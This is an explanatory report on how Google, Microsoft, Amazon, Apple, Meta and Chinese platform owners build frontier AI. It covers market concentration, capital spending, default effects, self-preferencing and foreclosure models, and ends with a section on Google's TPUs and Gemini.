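# Big Tech platform owners as developers of frontier AI

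## Which platform owners build frontier AI, and what they control

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable at a given time. These models write prose and software, interpret images, answer questions in most fields and, in recent versions, work through long tasks on their own. Some developers, most notably OpenAI and Anthropic, are independent labs that built their businesses around their models, without a large cloud, operating system or app platform. Others are platform owners, which control something other companies depend on, such as a cloud (data centers whose computing power they rent out), an operating system, an app store, a search engine or a messaging app. The American companies that best fit this description are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Meta. In China, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei hold comparable positions.

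### What building and running a model takes

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, code and images, adjusting the parameters step by step to improve its predictions. Further rounds of training teach it to follow instructions and complete tasks. Training occupies many thousands of specialized processors for weeks or months. These processors usually sit close together on fast connections because each adjustment draws on results from all of them. Running the finished model is a separate cost that grows with use, since every request takes computing power. Developers pay most of the training cost before any customer pays them.

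Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that developers also have to pay for fast memory, networking, electricity, cooling, engineers and repeated experiments. Marciniak argues that such large fixed costs favor companies that can finance a project from their own funds or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. The advantage can also grow over time, since more computing power makes better models possible, better models bring in customers, and the revenue pays for the next data center. Marciniak bases this argument on a literature review and does not measure how strong the loop is. The independent labs also don't fit it well. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier without first owning a cloud, though the cost of computing led them to rent it from companies they compete with.

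### The layers between a chip and a user

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry as a network of organizations that supply one another with chips, computing power, models and money. In each exchange, the supplier is "upstream" and the customer is "downstream."

Five layers matter for platform owners. In the first, designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC produce the chips. Cloud providers install the chips in data centers and rent out the capacity. Model developers use that capacity to train and run models. Application makers turn models into products such as chatbots and coding tools. The last layer is distribution, which is how products reach people, such as through preinstallation on a phone, a listing in an app store, or a button in office software. One organization can work in several layers at once. Cen and colleagues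 give the example of a cloud provider that also trains models and distributes applications.

When someone asks Google's Gemini assistant a question on an Android phone, Google provides the operating system, application and model, and runs the model in its own data center on a processor it designed. If that person instead asks ChatGPT on an iPhone, Apple provides the operating system and app store, while OpenAI provides the application and model, which run in data centers that OpenAI largely rents, mostly on Nvidia's chips.

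### Who controls what

The five American companies came to AI from different businesses, and those businesses still bring in most of their money. Google's parent company, Alphabet, gets about half its revenue from search and related advertising, based on the quarterly figures in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Microsoft sells Windows, office software and cloud computing. Amazon is best known as a retailer, but its cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), earned $17.8 billion of the $28.1 billion in operating income that Amazon (2026) reported for July to September. Apple (2026) had revenue of $479 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September, and more than half came from the iPhone, according to Evans's *Apple Q4 financials* (2026). Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and depends on advertising for its revenue.

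| Company | Own AI chip | Cloud for rent | Operating system | Main apps and services | Frontier model of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Google Cloud | Android, ChromeOS | Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps, Gemini | Yes: Gemini |
| Microsoft | Maia | Azure | Windows | Microsoft 365, Copilot, Bing, LinkedIn | Partly: its MAI models, alongside OpenAI's |
| Amazon | Trainium | AWS | Only on its own TV devices, tablets and speakers | Amazon store, Alexa, Prime Video | Partly: its Nova models, alongside other developers' |
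| Apple | For its own devices and servers | None | iOS, macOS | App Store, Siri, Safari, Messages | No: Siri relies on a Google model |
| Meta | MTIA | Data centers mainly for itself | Only on its headsets | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Muse | Yes: Muse Wonder |

Only Google has an unqualified entry in every column. The last column involves some judgment, because no fixed line separates frontier models from the rest. Gemini belongs on any list of frontier models. Meta (2026) called Muse Wonder, launched in the third quarter, "our first frontier model", although the company had been releasing large models for years. Microsoft and Amazon both train general-purpose models, but the strongest models they offer customers come from other developers.

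The Chinese companies control different combinations of the same layers. Alibaba combines online shopping with a large cloud business. Tencent owns WeChat, the messaging app that people in China also use to pay and shop, and ByteDance owns the video app Douyin and the assistant Doubao. Huawei makes AI chips as well as phones with its own operating system. All four train large models, as does the search company Baidu.

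Two American companies, Nvidia and SpaceX, are borderline cases. Nvidia trains models but matters mainly as the supplier of chips to nearly everyone else. SpaceX owns both the model developer xAI and the social network X, but few other AI companies depend on X to reach their users.

### How much the platform owners earn and spend

Renting out computing power is a very large business, and it is growing faster than it has for years. AWS took in $46.0 billion between July and September 2026, up 39% from a year earlier, its fastest growth in nearly five years, according to Amazon. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release reported 48% growth for Azure, and Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) put Azure's revenue at $33.2 billion. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion, bringing the total for the three to about $110 billion for the quarter. The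 figures are not fully comparable because Google Cloud's revenue includes subscriptions to office software. Microsoft also publishes a broader "Microsoft Cloud" total, $63.9 billion in the same quarter, but it includes Microsoft's own office subscriptions, which makes it a poor comparison with AWS.

Capital spending, the money a company puts into buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets, has risen with the demand:

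- Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the quarter, against $24 billion a year earlier. It expects about $200 billion for 2026 and $300 billion for 2027, as Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reported.
- Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the quarter, according to 鲍, in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, an account of the company's call with investors. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, still expects $220 billion for the year, up from $128 billion in 2025, wrote D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.
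- Microsoft spent $45.2 billion and expects about $170 billion for 2026. These figures come from 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.
- Meta raised the low end of its forecast for 2026 to $135 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s $74.5 Billion Fourth-Quarter Revenue Midpoint Exceeds Analysts’ Average* (2026).

These forecasts total roughly $725 billion for 2026, using the low end of Meta's range. Gerut writes of $2 trillion in two years, without naming the companies or the years. The four forecasts for 2026 are far below that, so the $2 trillion must include other companies' spending or a steep rise in 2027. Not all of the $725 billion goes into AI. Amazon's share includes robots and satellites. Microsoft spent about 75% of the quarter's total on short-lived assets, mainly processors.

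Apple is the exception, with capital spending of about $9 billion for the fiscal year, less than Alphabet spends in three weeks. That estimate is the difference between Apple's operating cash flow, which Evans gives as $145.1 billion, and its free cash flow (what remains after capital spending), which an analyst quoted by Evans puts at $136 billion.

The others have begun to spend more cash than their operations generate. Amazon's free cash flow over the past twelve months was minus $42.4 billion, and the company attributes the change mainly to investment in AI. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the quarter, even though its operating income rose by 30%. In June, Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares. It has also already contracted for much of its future spending. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports $924.4 billion of purchase commitments in Alphabet's quarterly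 filing, for chips, servers and electricity but also for video rights.

### How concentrated each layer is

Economists and competition authorities often measure how few companies share a market with the Herfindahl index, also called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index or HHI. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four companies with 25% each score 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one of the four holds 70% and the others 10% each, the score is 5,200 (4,900 + 3 × 100), because squaring gives large shares extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is four in the first example and just under two in the second. US authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

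Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put the layers of AI supply on this scale. Developers of frontier models scored about 490 in 2025, equivalent to a market of about twenty equal rivals. Cloud infrastructure scored 1,410, equivalent to seven. Scores are much higher further upstream. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and only three companies make, scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and logic into a working chip, scores 8,100 because TSMC does about 90% of it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that step has the maximum score. Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI has focused on the layer where concentration is lowest.

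The ranking of the upstream layers is hard to dispute, but the low score for developers is less reliable. It appears to be based on the number of models released, and the underlying data include 164 "frontier" models for 2025, a much looser standard than "among the most capable in existence". By that method, a company with ten middling releases counts for more than a company with one leading model. Akimitsu also gives a score weighted by use, about 1,150, but the usage data come from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to run, accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026. The data also exclude people who use the assistant that came with their phone.

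Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63% of the cloud market. Even if they split that equally, at 21% each, they would contribute 1,323 points, so they account for nearly all of the cloud score of 1,410. The score stays under the official threshold because many small providers divide the rest of the market. The shares are based on revenue, which Akimitsu uses as a proxy for installed computing capacity. Processors that a company keeps for its own use earn no cloud revenue, so the index leaves out most of the capacity Meta is building.

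Scoring each layer separately also leaves out the ties between layers. Marciniak points out that several models may be on offer while all of them depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform. For example, in its latest results Amazon listed new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI unit and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai on Bedrock, its service for renting access to models. These five developers compete at the model layer, but a business that uses Bedrock buys access to all their models from Amazon. Amazon also has a stake in Anthropic, and Microsoft has one in OpenAI, but a Herfindahl index counts each pair as unrelated companies. Cen and colleagues built their map to record such links. It covers about 9,700 organizations and draws on more than 13,000 public documents, but it doesn't include deals that the parties keep private.

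Akimitsu's chain, in which concentration rises toward the raw materials, also stops at the model, with no score for operating systems, app stores or search engines. Apple and Google supply the operating systems of almost all smartphones outside China, and a market split between two companies cannot score below 5,000. With distribution added, concentration is lowest at the model and higher toward both the raw materials and the users. Many new developers have trained competitive models, but one firm supplies about 86% of AI processors, three companies dominate the rental of computing power, and on a phone the developers' products have to run on an operating system from Apple or Google, which both offer their own assistants.

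## How owning a platform can help an AI developer or hurt its rivals

A platform owner can use its assets both to make its AI cheaper or better and to keep rivals from reaching customers. Competition authorities generally welcome lower costs and worry about rivals being shut out, but a single decision often has both effects. For example, a phone maker that preinstalls its own assistant saves buyers the trouble of finding one, but also gives them less reason to consider a rival's.

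### Computing power, money and data

A cloud provider's own AI team gets computing power at cost, while an independent lab pays the provider's markup. Between July and September 2026, AWS's operating income was about 39% of its revenue. That figure covers all AWS services, including storage and databases, so the markup on AI computing could be higher or lower. The saving shrinks when data centers are full, because Amazon then gives up rental income on every processor its own model developers use.

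Security of supply may matter more than price. In a shortage, the owner of the data centers decides who has to wait for computing capacity, and a lab that rents can rely only on its contracts. Marciniak adds that common ownership makes it cheaper to coordinate the layers. But customers who have adapted their data, security processes and staff skills to one provider find it expensive to leave.

A platform owner can also pay for training runs with profits from search, shopping or advertising, while an independent lab has to keep raising money from investors. This advantage has narrowed as spending has grown, and even Alphabet has turned to selling shares.

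The value of user data is harder to judge. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used internal logs from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, to estimate how much results improve as an engine handles more queries. Results did improve, but the gains tapered off quickly. They estimate that Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches that lead to a click from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work speculative, and it concerns search rankings, not the training of language models. Personal data may help an AI assistant in a different way. An assistant that can read someone's email and calendar can do more for that person, and a rival without that access can't make up the difference with a better model.

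### What defaults do

A default is the option a user gets without choosing. People may keep it because switching takes effort, they never think about it, or they wrongly believe the alternative is worse. The remedy depends on the reason. Allcott and colleagues designed a field experiment to distinguish these reasons.

In March and April 2024, they recruited American desktop users through Prolific, an online survey panel, and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The results cover the 1,461 people who kept it for two months, 96% of whom used Google at the start. The researchers divided the Google users at random into a control group and three others:

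- **Active choice.** Participants named the search engine they wanted as their default and got help setting it. Only 1.2% switched to Bing.
- **Default change.** Participants could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, after which nobody reminded them to switch back. Of the 81% who accepted, many stayed: Bing still had 60% of this group's searches after two weeks and 46% after two months.
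- **Switch bonus.** Participants could earn money, in most cases $10, by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to make a fresh choice. At $10, 58% switched, and a third of those kept Bing.

Hardly anyone switched from Google to Bing after being walked through the settings, which suggests that effort and forgetfulness were not the main things keeping people on Google. Two weeks of using Bing made a much bigger difference, and 66% of the people who then stayed with it said it was better than they had expected. In the default-change group, however, 42% of those still using Bing at the end said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, while 38% said they preferred it.

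From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their default, that the effort of switching is negligible, and that Google users underrate Bing. Correcting all of this would raise Bing's share of the US desktop market from 11% to 24%, so Google would still have about three-quarters of users. Asking people to choose a search engine when they install Chrome would add only 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share. Making Bing the default everywhere would add 39 points but leave users worse off by the equivalent of $73 each per year, because many would be stuck with an engine they like less. The most promising remedy was a delayed choice, in which people start with Bing and choose later. It would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

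Three of the five authors have worked at Microsoft Research, one has consulted for Google in litigation, and Microsoft supplied the Bing logs. The experiment also left out phones, where switching may be harder. According to Axios' *Google rival's study urges letting mobile users pick search defaults* (2020), the search company DuckDuckGo tested a choice menu on 12,000 people and predicted that it would reduce Google's share of US mobile search by 20%. But DuckDuckGo competes with Google, and its menu was a simulation. The real choice screen that Google introduced on Android phones in the EU had only a small effect, as Allcott and colleagues note. Mozilla, which has an interest in the issue because it makes a rival browser, warns in *Can browser choice screens be effective* (2023) that a choice screen works less well if the maker of the operating system lists its own browser first.

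Better evidence on phones may come from an experiment described in *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026). The experiment has fifteen groups, nine of them on iPhones. Small automated scripts change the default for some participants, and exported browser histories record what people then do. The paper has no results yet.

Defaults can help challengers as well as protect the leader. *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2024) argues on theoretical grounds that a dominant company's defaults usually harm consumers when they cover a large share of users, while narrower defaults, especially for companies that lag behind, can encourage entry and investment. Defaults for AI assistants can combine features of both cases. The most popular assistant, ChatGPT, belongs to an independent lab, so a platform owner that promotes its own assistant is often promoting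 a challenger, but a default on Android also covers a very large share of phone users.

### Whether AI assistants follow the same pattern

No one appears to have published an experiment of this kind on AI assistants. The closest is *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, a registered experiment that ran from January to April 2026. Participants chose among hypothetical assistants that differed in provider, performance and price, so it can't measure the effect of preinstalling an assistant on a phone.

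Surveys give some indication. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026, also through Prolific. Zou, who works at the company Profound, counted an assistant as a person's main one if it handled most of their tasks. The last column below is the second figure divided by the first.

| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Share of its users who make it their main one |
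|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% | 33% |
| Copilot | 35% | 4% | 12% |
| Claude | 34% | 7% | 21% |
| Meta AI | 21% | 0.6% | 3% |

Google, Microsoft and Meta can put their assistants in front of enormous numbers of people, and many try them, but far fewer adopt them as their main tool. Meta AI is the clearest example, since a fifth of respondents use it and almost none rely on it. A survey can't show how popular these assistants would be without their platforms, and Gemini might well have fewer users if it weren't on Android. But if distribution alone were enough, Copilot and Meta AI would have much higher figures in the last two columns.

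People can use several assistants at once, which is the usual reply to worries about defaults. Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different assistants for different kinds of task. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found that 82% of active users had used at least two, though it recruited mostly on technology forums. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who came to it from a competitor. The paper attributes the gap to habit, but people who started elsewhere may have had different needs.

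As users become familiar with an assistant, it also accumulates information about them. In the interviews for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), one participant who moved between several models kept using Gemini for a hobby because it already had information about their love of birds. Teaching Claude the same things, the participant said, would be "just too annoying." This suggests that the barriers to switching differ from those in web search. Most Google users had little experience of Bing, though they could switch to it with almost no effort. Most users of AI assistants have already tried more than one, but switching may become harder each month as their history builds up.

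People's lack of experience with their assistants still seems to hold back some independent labs. Among people who knew of Claude but hadn't used it, 41% put it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 76% of its users. Allcott and colleagues could attribute a similar gap for Bing to experience because they paid people to try it. Claude's users chose it themselves, so some may have trusted it before they used it.

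### Favoring one's own product

Self-preferencing occurs when a platform owner favors its own product over rivals' on its platform. For example, a search engine can list its own shopping service first, and a hotel-booking assistant can send users to its owner's travel site. Google's restrictions on what rival assistants can do on Android raise the same issue.

Allcott and colleagues also produced some evidence on how much placement matters. For some of the people they paid to use Bing, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each page. The results these people clicked were ones Bing had originally ranked about fifth on average, compared with between first and second without the reversal, so many people clicked on whatever was near the top. They rated Bing's quality lower as a result, but the researchers couldn't detect a fall in its market share. They estimated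 a loss of 3.4 percentage points, with a margin of error that included both zero and a loss of 9. A search engine may therefore be able to redirect a lot of traffic before it loses many users. *An engine not a camera* (2024) describes a similar experiment on Google and Bing, prompted by the European Commission's case against Google over its shopping service.

An assistant that returns a single answer can favor its owner's services more easily than one that lists several options, because the user sees no alternatives. The counterargument is that a company's own service is sometimes the best choice, or works better with the assistant because the same company built both. To tell favoritism from quality, an auditor would need an independent measure of which service was better for each request.

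### When it pays to shut out a rival

Foreclosure means denying rivals an input or a route to customers, or making it more expensive, so that they can't compete effectively. A platform owner that does this often gives up money it makes from supplying those rivals. Suppose it makes $3 a month on each customer of a rival, perhaps by renting the rival computing power, and $10 a month on each user of its own assistant. If it drives off 100 of the rival's customers, it loses $300 a month. It comes out ahead if 40 of them switch to its own assistant, which brings in $400 a month, but not if only 20 switch, which brings in $200.

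The break-even share is the wholesale margin divided by the retail margin, here 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. Different margins change the answer a great deal:

| Wholesale margin per month | Retail margin per month | Foreclosure pays if the share who switch is |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $10 | above 30% |
| $3 | $30 | above 10% |
| $6 | $10 | above 60% |
| $3 | $4 | above 75% |
| $3 | $2 | never high enough |
| $0 | $10 | above zero |

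A company that earns little from its own assistant should prefer supplying its rivals to excluding them. But a platform owner that charges rivals nothing for access gives up no profit on access by excluding them, which is relevant to Meta's exclusion of rival chatbots from WhatsApp. A cloud provider with no spare capacity also gives up little, because another customer will rent the processors that the rival would have used.

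The share who switch also depends on who else is in the market. If people who leave an assistant spread across the others in proportion to the main-assistant shares in Zou's survey, Gemini would pick up about 61% of the people who left ChatGPT but only 27% of those who left Claude, because most of Claude's former users would go to ChatGPT. With margins of $3 and $10, Google would gain by driving users away from ChatGPT and lose slightly by driving them away from Claude. Microsoft's Copilot would pick up only 10% of ChatGPT's former users, so foreclosure would be unprofitable for Microsoft at those margins. The assumption is crude, since a programmer who gives up Claude may look for another coding specialist, but the example shows why the same tactic can be profitable for one platform owner and not another.

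Refusing to deal with a rival is riskier when the rival can buy elsewhere. Suppose a cloud provider cuts off a rival with 1,000 customers, and the rival loses 100 of them while moving to another cloud. The provider gives up $3,000 a month in wholesale margin and gains only $1,000, even if all 100 customers switch to it. If it had instead given the rival slightly worse service, the rival might have stayed and lost the same 100 customers, costing the provider only $300 a month in wholesale margin.

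### Worse service instead of a refusal

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) formally models this subtler tactic. One company sells inference (running a trained model on request) to application makers and also has its own application. Each application's quality is a weighted average of the service it gets from the provider (speed, reliability, access to features) and its maker's effort. The provider first sets its price and the quality of service for everyone. Rivals then decide whether to enter, all the companies choose their effort and prices, and users pick an application. The rivals are identical, and users who leave one application spread over the rest in proportion to market share, as in the Gemini example above.

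The provider gives its own application better service if

α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is the profit the provider's own application gains from a wider gap in service. α is the weight of the provider's service in an application's quality, m is the provider's margin on its own application, S is that application's market share, and s is the share of each rival. The right side is the wholesale revenue the provider loses as rivals leave. It depends on the access price p, the probability ρ that a rival is active, the sensitivity η of that probability to the quality of service, and the quality q that rivals receive. This is the same comparison as in the $3 and $10 example. The gap in service widens with the provider's margin and with the importance of inference to the product, and it narrows if access is expensive or rivals can easily leave.

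Besanson adds three extensions. In one, which has two periods, the provider treats everyone equally at first, then lets the service get worse once rivals have built their products around its model, stopping just short of the point where they would pay to switch. In another, an assistant sends more requests to its owner's tools when users are inattentive and outsiders can't see how it chooses.

The last extension covers a provider that withholds its strongest model from most customers. Besanson shows that this can be profitable, but accepts that safety may justify it if the provider publishes its reasons, gives access to competitors with a legitimate need, and sets out a path to wider release. By that standard, Besanson finds no fault with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit Claude Mythos Preview to about twelve partners, including Google and Microsoft.

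The model's application to real companies is much weaker. On a scale from 0 to 1, Besanson puts the expected gap in service at 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business, and calls these scores illustrative. They don't follow from the formula. With the values given for Google (α of 0.8, a margin of 0.4 and twenty rivals), the left side of the inequality can't exceed about 0.08, and the gap must be smaller than that. Besanson also says Microsoft has no foundation model of its own, overlooking its MAI models. But OpenAI's high score reflects a correct point in the model, that a company without an operating system can still have a motive for foreclosure if its customers are also its competitors.

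No public data show whether any provider does this. Besanson proposes an audit that would send identical requests through a company's own product and its paid interface for developers, then compare speed, errors and limits. Even if the audit found a difference, its cause could be unclear. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, some developers complained that its predecessor had become worse and suspected that Anthropic was moving computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately, and Besanson notes that a shortage of capacity or a change in what users asked for could have produced the same complaints.

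The model's most important simplification is that it has only one provider. Application makers can choose among several, and many use software that sends each request to whichever model suits it. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that apps on the marketplace OpenRouter commonly used several models at the same time, which limits how badly any one supplier can treat them. Fradkin also found that some new models mainly took business from competitors while others mainly attracted new use, so models aren't perfect substitutes. Zou's survey also suggests this, since Claude was the main assistant for a third of coding tasks but only 7% of users overall. An app that summarizes emails can therefore threaten to switch suppliers more easily than one whose customers expect the best coding model.

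### When common ownership helps users

The first general argument for integration is that it removes markups. If a developer charges a fee each time someone uses its model, a company that builds a product on the model keeps only part of the revenue and has less reason to improve the product. When one company owns both the model and the product, there is no such fee. The company can then lower prices or improve the product, and both parts of the business can still earn more than before.

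In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised November 2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues weigh this benefit against the loss of choice. Their model has a developer, a "deployer" that adapts the developer's model into a product, and a rival developer that enters in the second of two periods. Better adaptation brings more use. Experience with the first model makes it cheaper to adapt that model again, but doesn't help with the rival's. The first developer decides how much technical information to publish. Publishing more helps the deployer now but also makes it easier to switch later.

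When the companies are separate, the first developer's strategy depends on how much the deployer learns from experience. If the deployer learns little, the developer charges a high fee, publishes everything and lets the deployer leave. If the deployer learns more, the developer holds back information to keep it as a customer. If the deployer learns more still, the developer cuts its fee, because early use builds enough loyalty to make up for the discount.

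If the developer and deployer merge, the fee between them disappears, but in the main version of the paper's model the merged company must use its own AI model in both periods. In the paper's example, each unit of use earns 5 and a separate deployer pays a fee of 2.5, so the merger doubles the deployer's net revenue per unit and the amount of adaptation in the first period. In the second period, a separate deployer could have switched to the rival, which charges 0.5 and whose AI model costs little to adapt because of the published information. If experience is worth nothing, the merged company does less than half as much adaptation in that period as a separate deployer would.

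Experience can make up for this. With the same values, the merger raises the two companies' combined profit if early use cuts later adaptation costs by more than about 44%, but users benefit only if the cut exceeds about 52%. Between those figures, the companies would want to merge even though their users would be worse off. The percentages depend on the example, but the gap between them shows why a profitable merger isn't necessarily efficient. If the deployer would have stayed with the same developer anyway, the merger gives up no better alternative, and removing the fee benefits everyone in the model.

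Xu and colleagues also consider a merged company that can use the rival's model for part of its work, and find that users do better than when the company has to rely entirely on its own model. Microsoft and Amazon are closer to this position, since both offer other developers' models alongside their own. But if the company's own model has gained enough experience, the company may use it for everything, even when users would benefit from the rival's.

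The model leaves out some of the strongest arguments on both sides. It holds the quality of the AI models fixed, so a merger can't speed up research, and the rival appears in the second period whether or not it can expect any customers. Besanson allows for an effect on investment, and concludes that strict equal treatment of rivals would go too far if profits from a provider's own applications help pay for its data centers. But some of the savings don't require common ownership. A developer could charge a fixed subscription and supply each additional use at cost, which would remove the markup that discourages the deployer and leave the deployer free to change models when the contract ends.

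## Google: its own chips, cloud, search engine and frontier models

Google designs AI chips, runs them in its own data centers, trains its Gemini models on them, and offers those models through Search, Android, Chrome and its office software. No other American company covers all these layers. Even so, Google has fallen behind smaller rivals twice, in 2022 and 2023 and for most of 2026. It now rents chips to one of the labs that overtook it.

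### What Google saves by designing its own chips

Google's custom AI chip is the tensor processing unit (TPU). *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the project accelerated in 2013, when Google projected that its data centers would need twice the computing power if people used voice search for three minutes a day.

Running an AI model mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. In an ordinary processor, moving those numbers to and from memory can take more time and energy than the arithmetic. The first TPU reduced this movement with a square of 65,536 small multipliers, 256 on each side. Numbers enter at the edges, and each multiplier adds its product to a running total that it passes to a neighbor. The chip can therefore fetch a number once and use it many times. Jouppi and colleagues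 found the chip 15 to 30 times as fast as the other processors in Google's data centers at the time, and 30 to 80 times as efficient per watt. The processors it was compared with are now more than ten years old, though, and Nvidia has since built similar units into its own chips.

Today the larger saving is probably on price. Nvidia's gross profit was 75% of its revenue in fiscal year 2025, so a processor that sold for $30,000 would have cost Nvidia about $7,500 to make. Google also pays a margin on its TPUs, to Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into chips that TSMC can manufacture. In an example with invented figures, Broadcom charges $15,000 for a chip that does the same work as the $30,000 one, and each generation costs Google $3 billion in design and software. Google would save money once it needed more than 200,000 chips ($3 billion ÷ $15,000 saved per chip), and at a million chips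 it would save $12 billion. This fixed cost is why few companies can afford to design such a chip, and why Google gains from finding outside customers to share it.

Cheap computing matters more to Google than to a company that only sells subscriptions, because most people who see an answer from Gemini pay nothing for it and advertising has to cover the cost.

### How Google fell behind ChatGPT

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. By 2021 Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, but did not release it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

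Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, explained to staff in December 2022 that Google had more to lose than OpenAI from a chatbot that made things up, CNBC reported. A chatbot also threatened the search business. A one-paragraph answer leaves less room for advertisements, and Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Google also had two AI labs, Google Brain and the London company DeepMind, which trained separate models and competed for computing power.

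Google's first response was a chatbot, Bard. A promotional clip for it contained an error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Google could have put Bard in front of billions of people through Search and Android, but that reach made an unreliable chatbot riskier to release.

In April 2023 Google merged the two labs into Google DeepMind, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, and gave them one family of models to work on. The first of these models, called Gemini, followed in December. They trailed OpenAI's at first, but Gemini 2.5 Pro led a widely used public ranking in the spring of 2025. Gemini 3, released that November, reportedly prompted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to declare a "code red". Google had much the same assets in 2025 as in 2022, but it now had a single research organization and was willing to release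 its models, which were the main differences.

### Where people meet Gemini

Google places Gemini differently in each of its products. In Search, many people see Gemini's summaries without asking, because AI Overviews puts them above the usual links. Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, and Alphabet said in July 2025 that more than 2 billion people a month used it. A separate AI Mode turns the search into a conversation. On Android phones, Google has been replacing the older Google Assistant with Gemini, and on many of them holding down the power button opens it. Chrome has a Gemini button that can answer questions about the pages a user has open.

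In January 2025 Google bundled Gemini into business subscriptions to Workspace, its office software, instead of selling it as an extra. It also raised the price of the standard business plan from $12 to $14 per user per month. Business customers now pay for Gemini even if they prefer ChatGPT or Claude. Workspace also stores the emails and documents that make an assistant useful at work.

Orders in the United States and the EU now require Google to open parts of Search and Android to rival AI services. Google has also brought responsibility for its models and products closer together. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who began leading Google DeepMind in August 2026, oversees model development, research, the Gemini app and the teams that work with outside developers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*.

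### What the user numbers show

Alphabet said on October 28, 2026 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (PPC Land, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*, 2026). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, which may include users of OpenAI products other than ChatGPT.

The two figures measure different things, since Google's counts monthly users and OpenAI's counts weekly users. A person who opens an app once in October counts as a user for that month but for only one week of it. Suppose 600 million of Gemini's billion monthly users come back every week and the other 400 million open it once a month. Gemini would then average about 690 million weekly users. Google publishes no weekly number, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Weekly users can never exceed monthly users, so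 if nearly all of OpenAI's total belongs to ChatGPT, ChatGPT leads by at least about 200 million on either measure.

Placement can't easily explain how fast Gemini grew, because many people were taking up assistants of every kind, and ChatGPT grew at about the same rate without its own operating system or search engine. Gemini's monthly users rose by 54% in the year. ChatGPT had just over 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025), so its total rose by roughly half.

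Gemini 4 can't explain the growth either. Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) put Gemini above 950 million monthly users in early August. Google announced the first Gemini 4 model eight weeks later, and on October 28 only selected users had access to that generation. At least 300 million of the 350 million new users therefore arrived in months when Google was mostly losing ground to OpenAI and Anthropic. This fits the idea that placement brings people in even when the model isn't the best. It may also be that most people never notice a gap at the frontier, and Google's cheaper models improved in those months.

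The clearest case of the product itself bringing in users came just before that year. Google added a new image editor to the Gemini app in August 2025, and in September the app reached the top of the US download chart for iPhones, on which Google couldn't preinstall it.

Gemini's placement in Google's products probably does more to get people to try it than to make them rely on it. In Zou's survey, nearly as many people had used Gemini as ChatGPT, but far fewer made it their main assistant. Gemini still did much better on that measure than Copilot or Meta AI, which Microsoft and Meta also place in their own products, so product quality must account for part of its position. Comparing Gemini's growth on Android and on iPhones would help separate the two causes, but Google doesn't publish those numbers.

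### Gemini 4 and the models ahead of it

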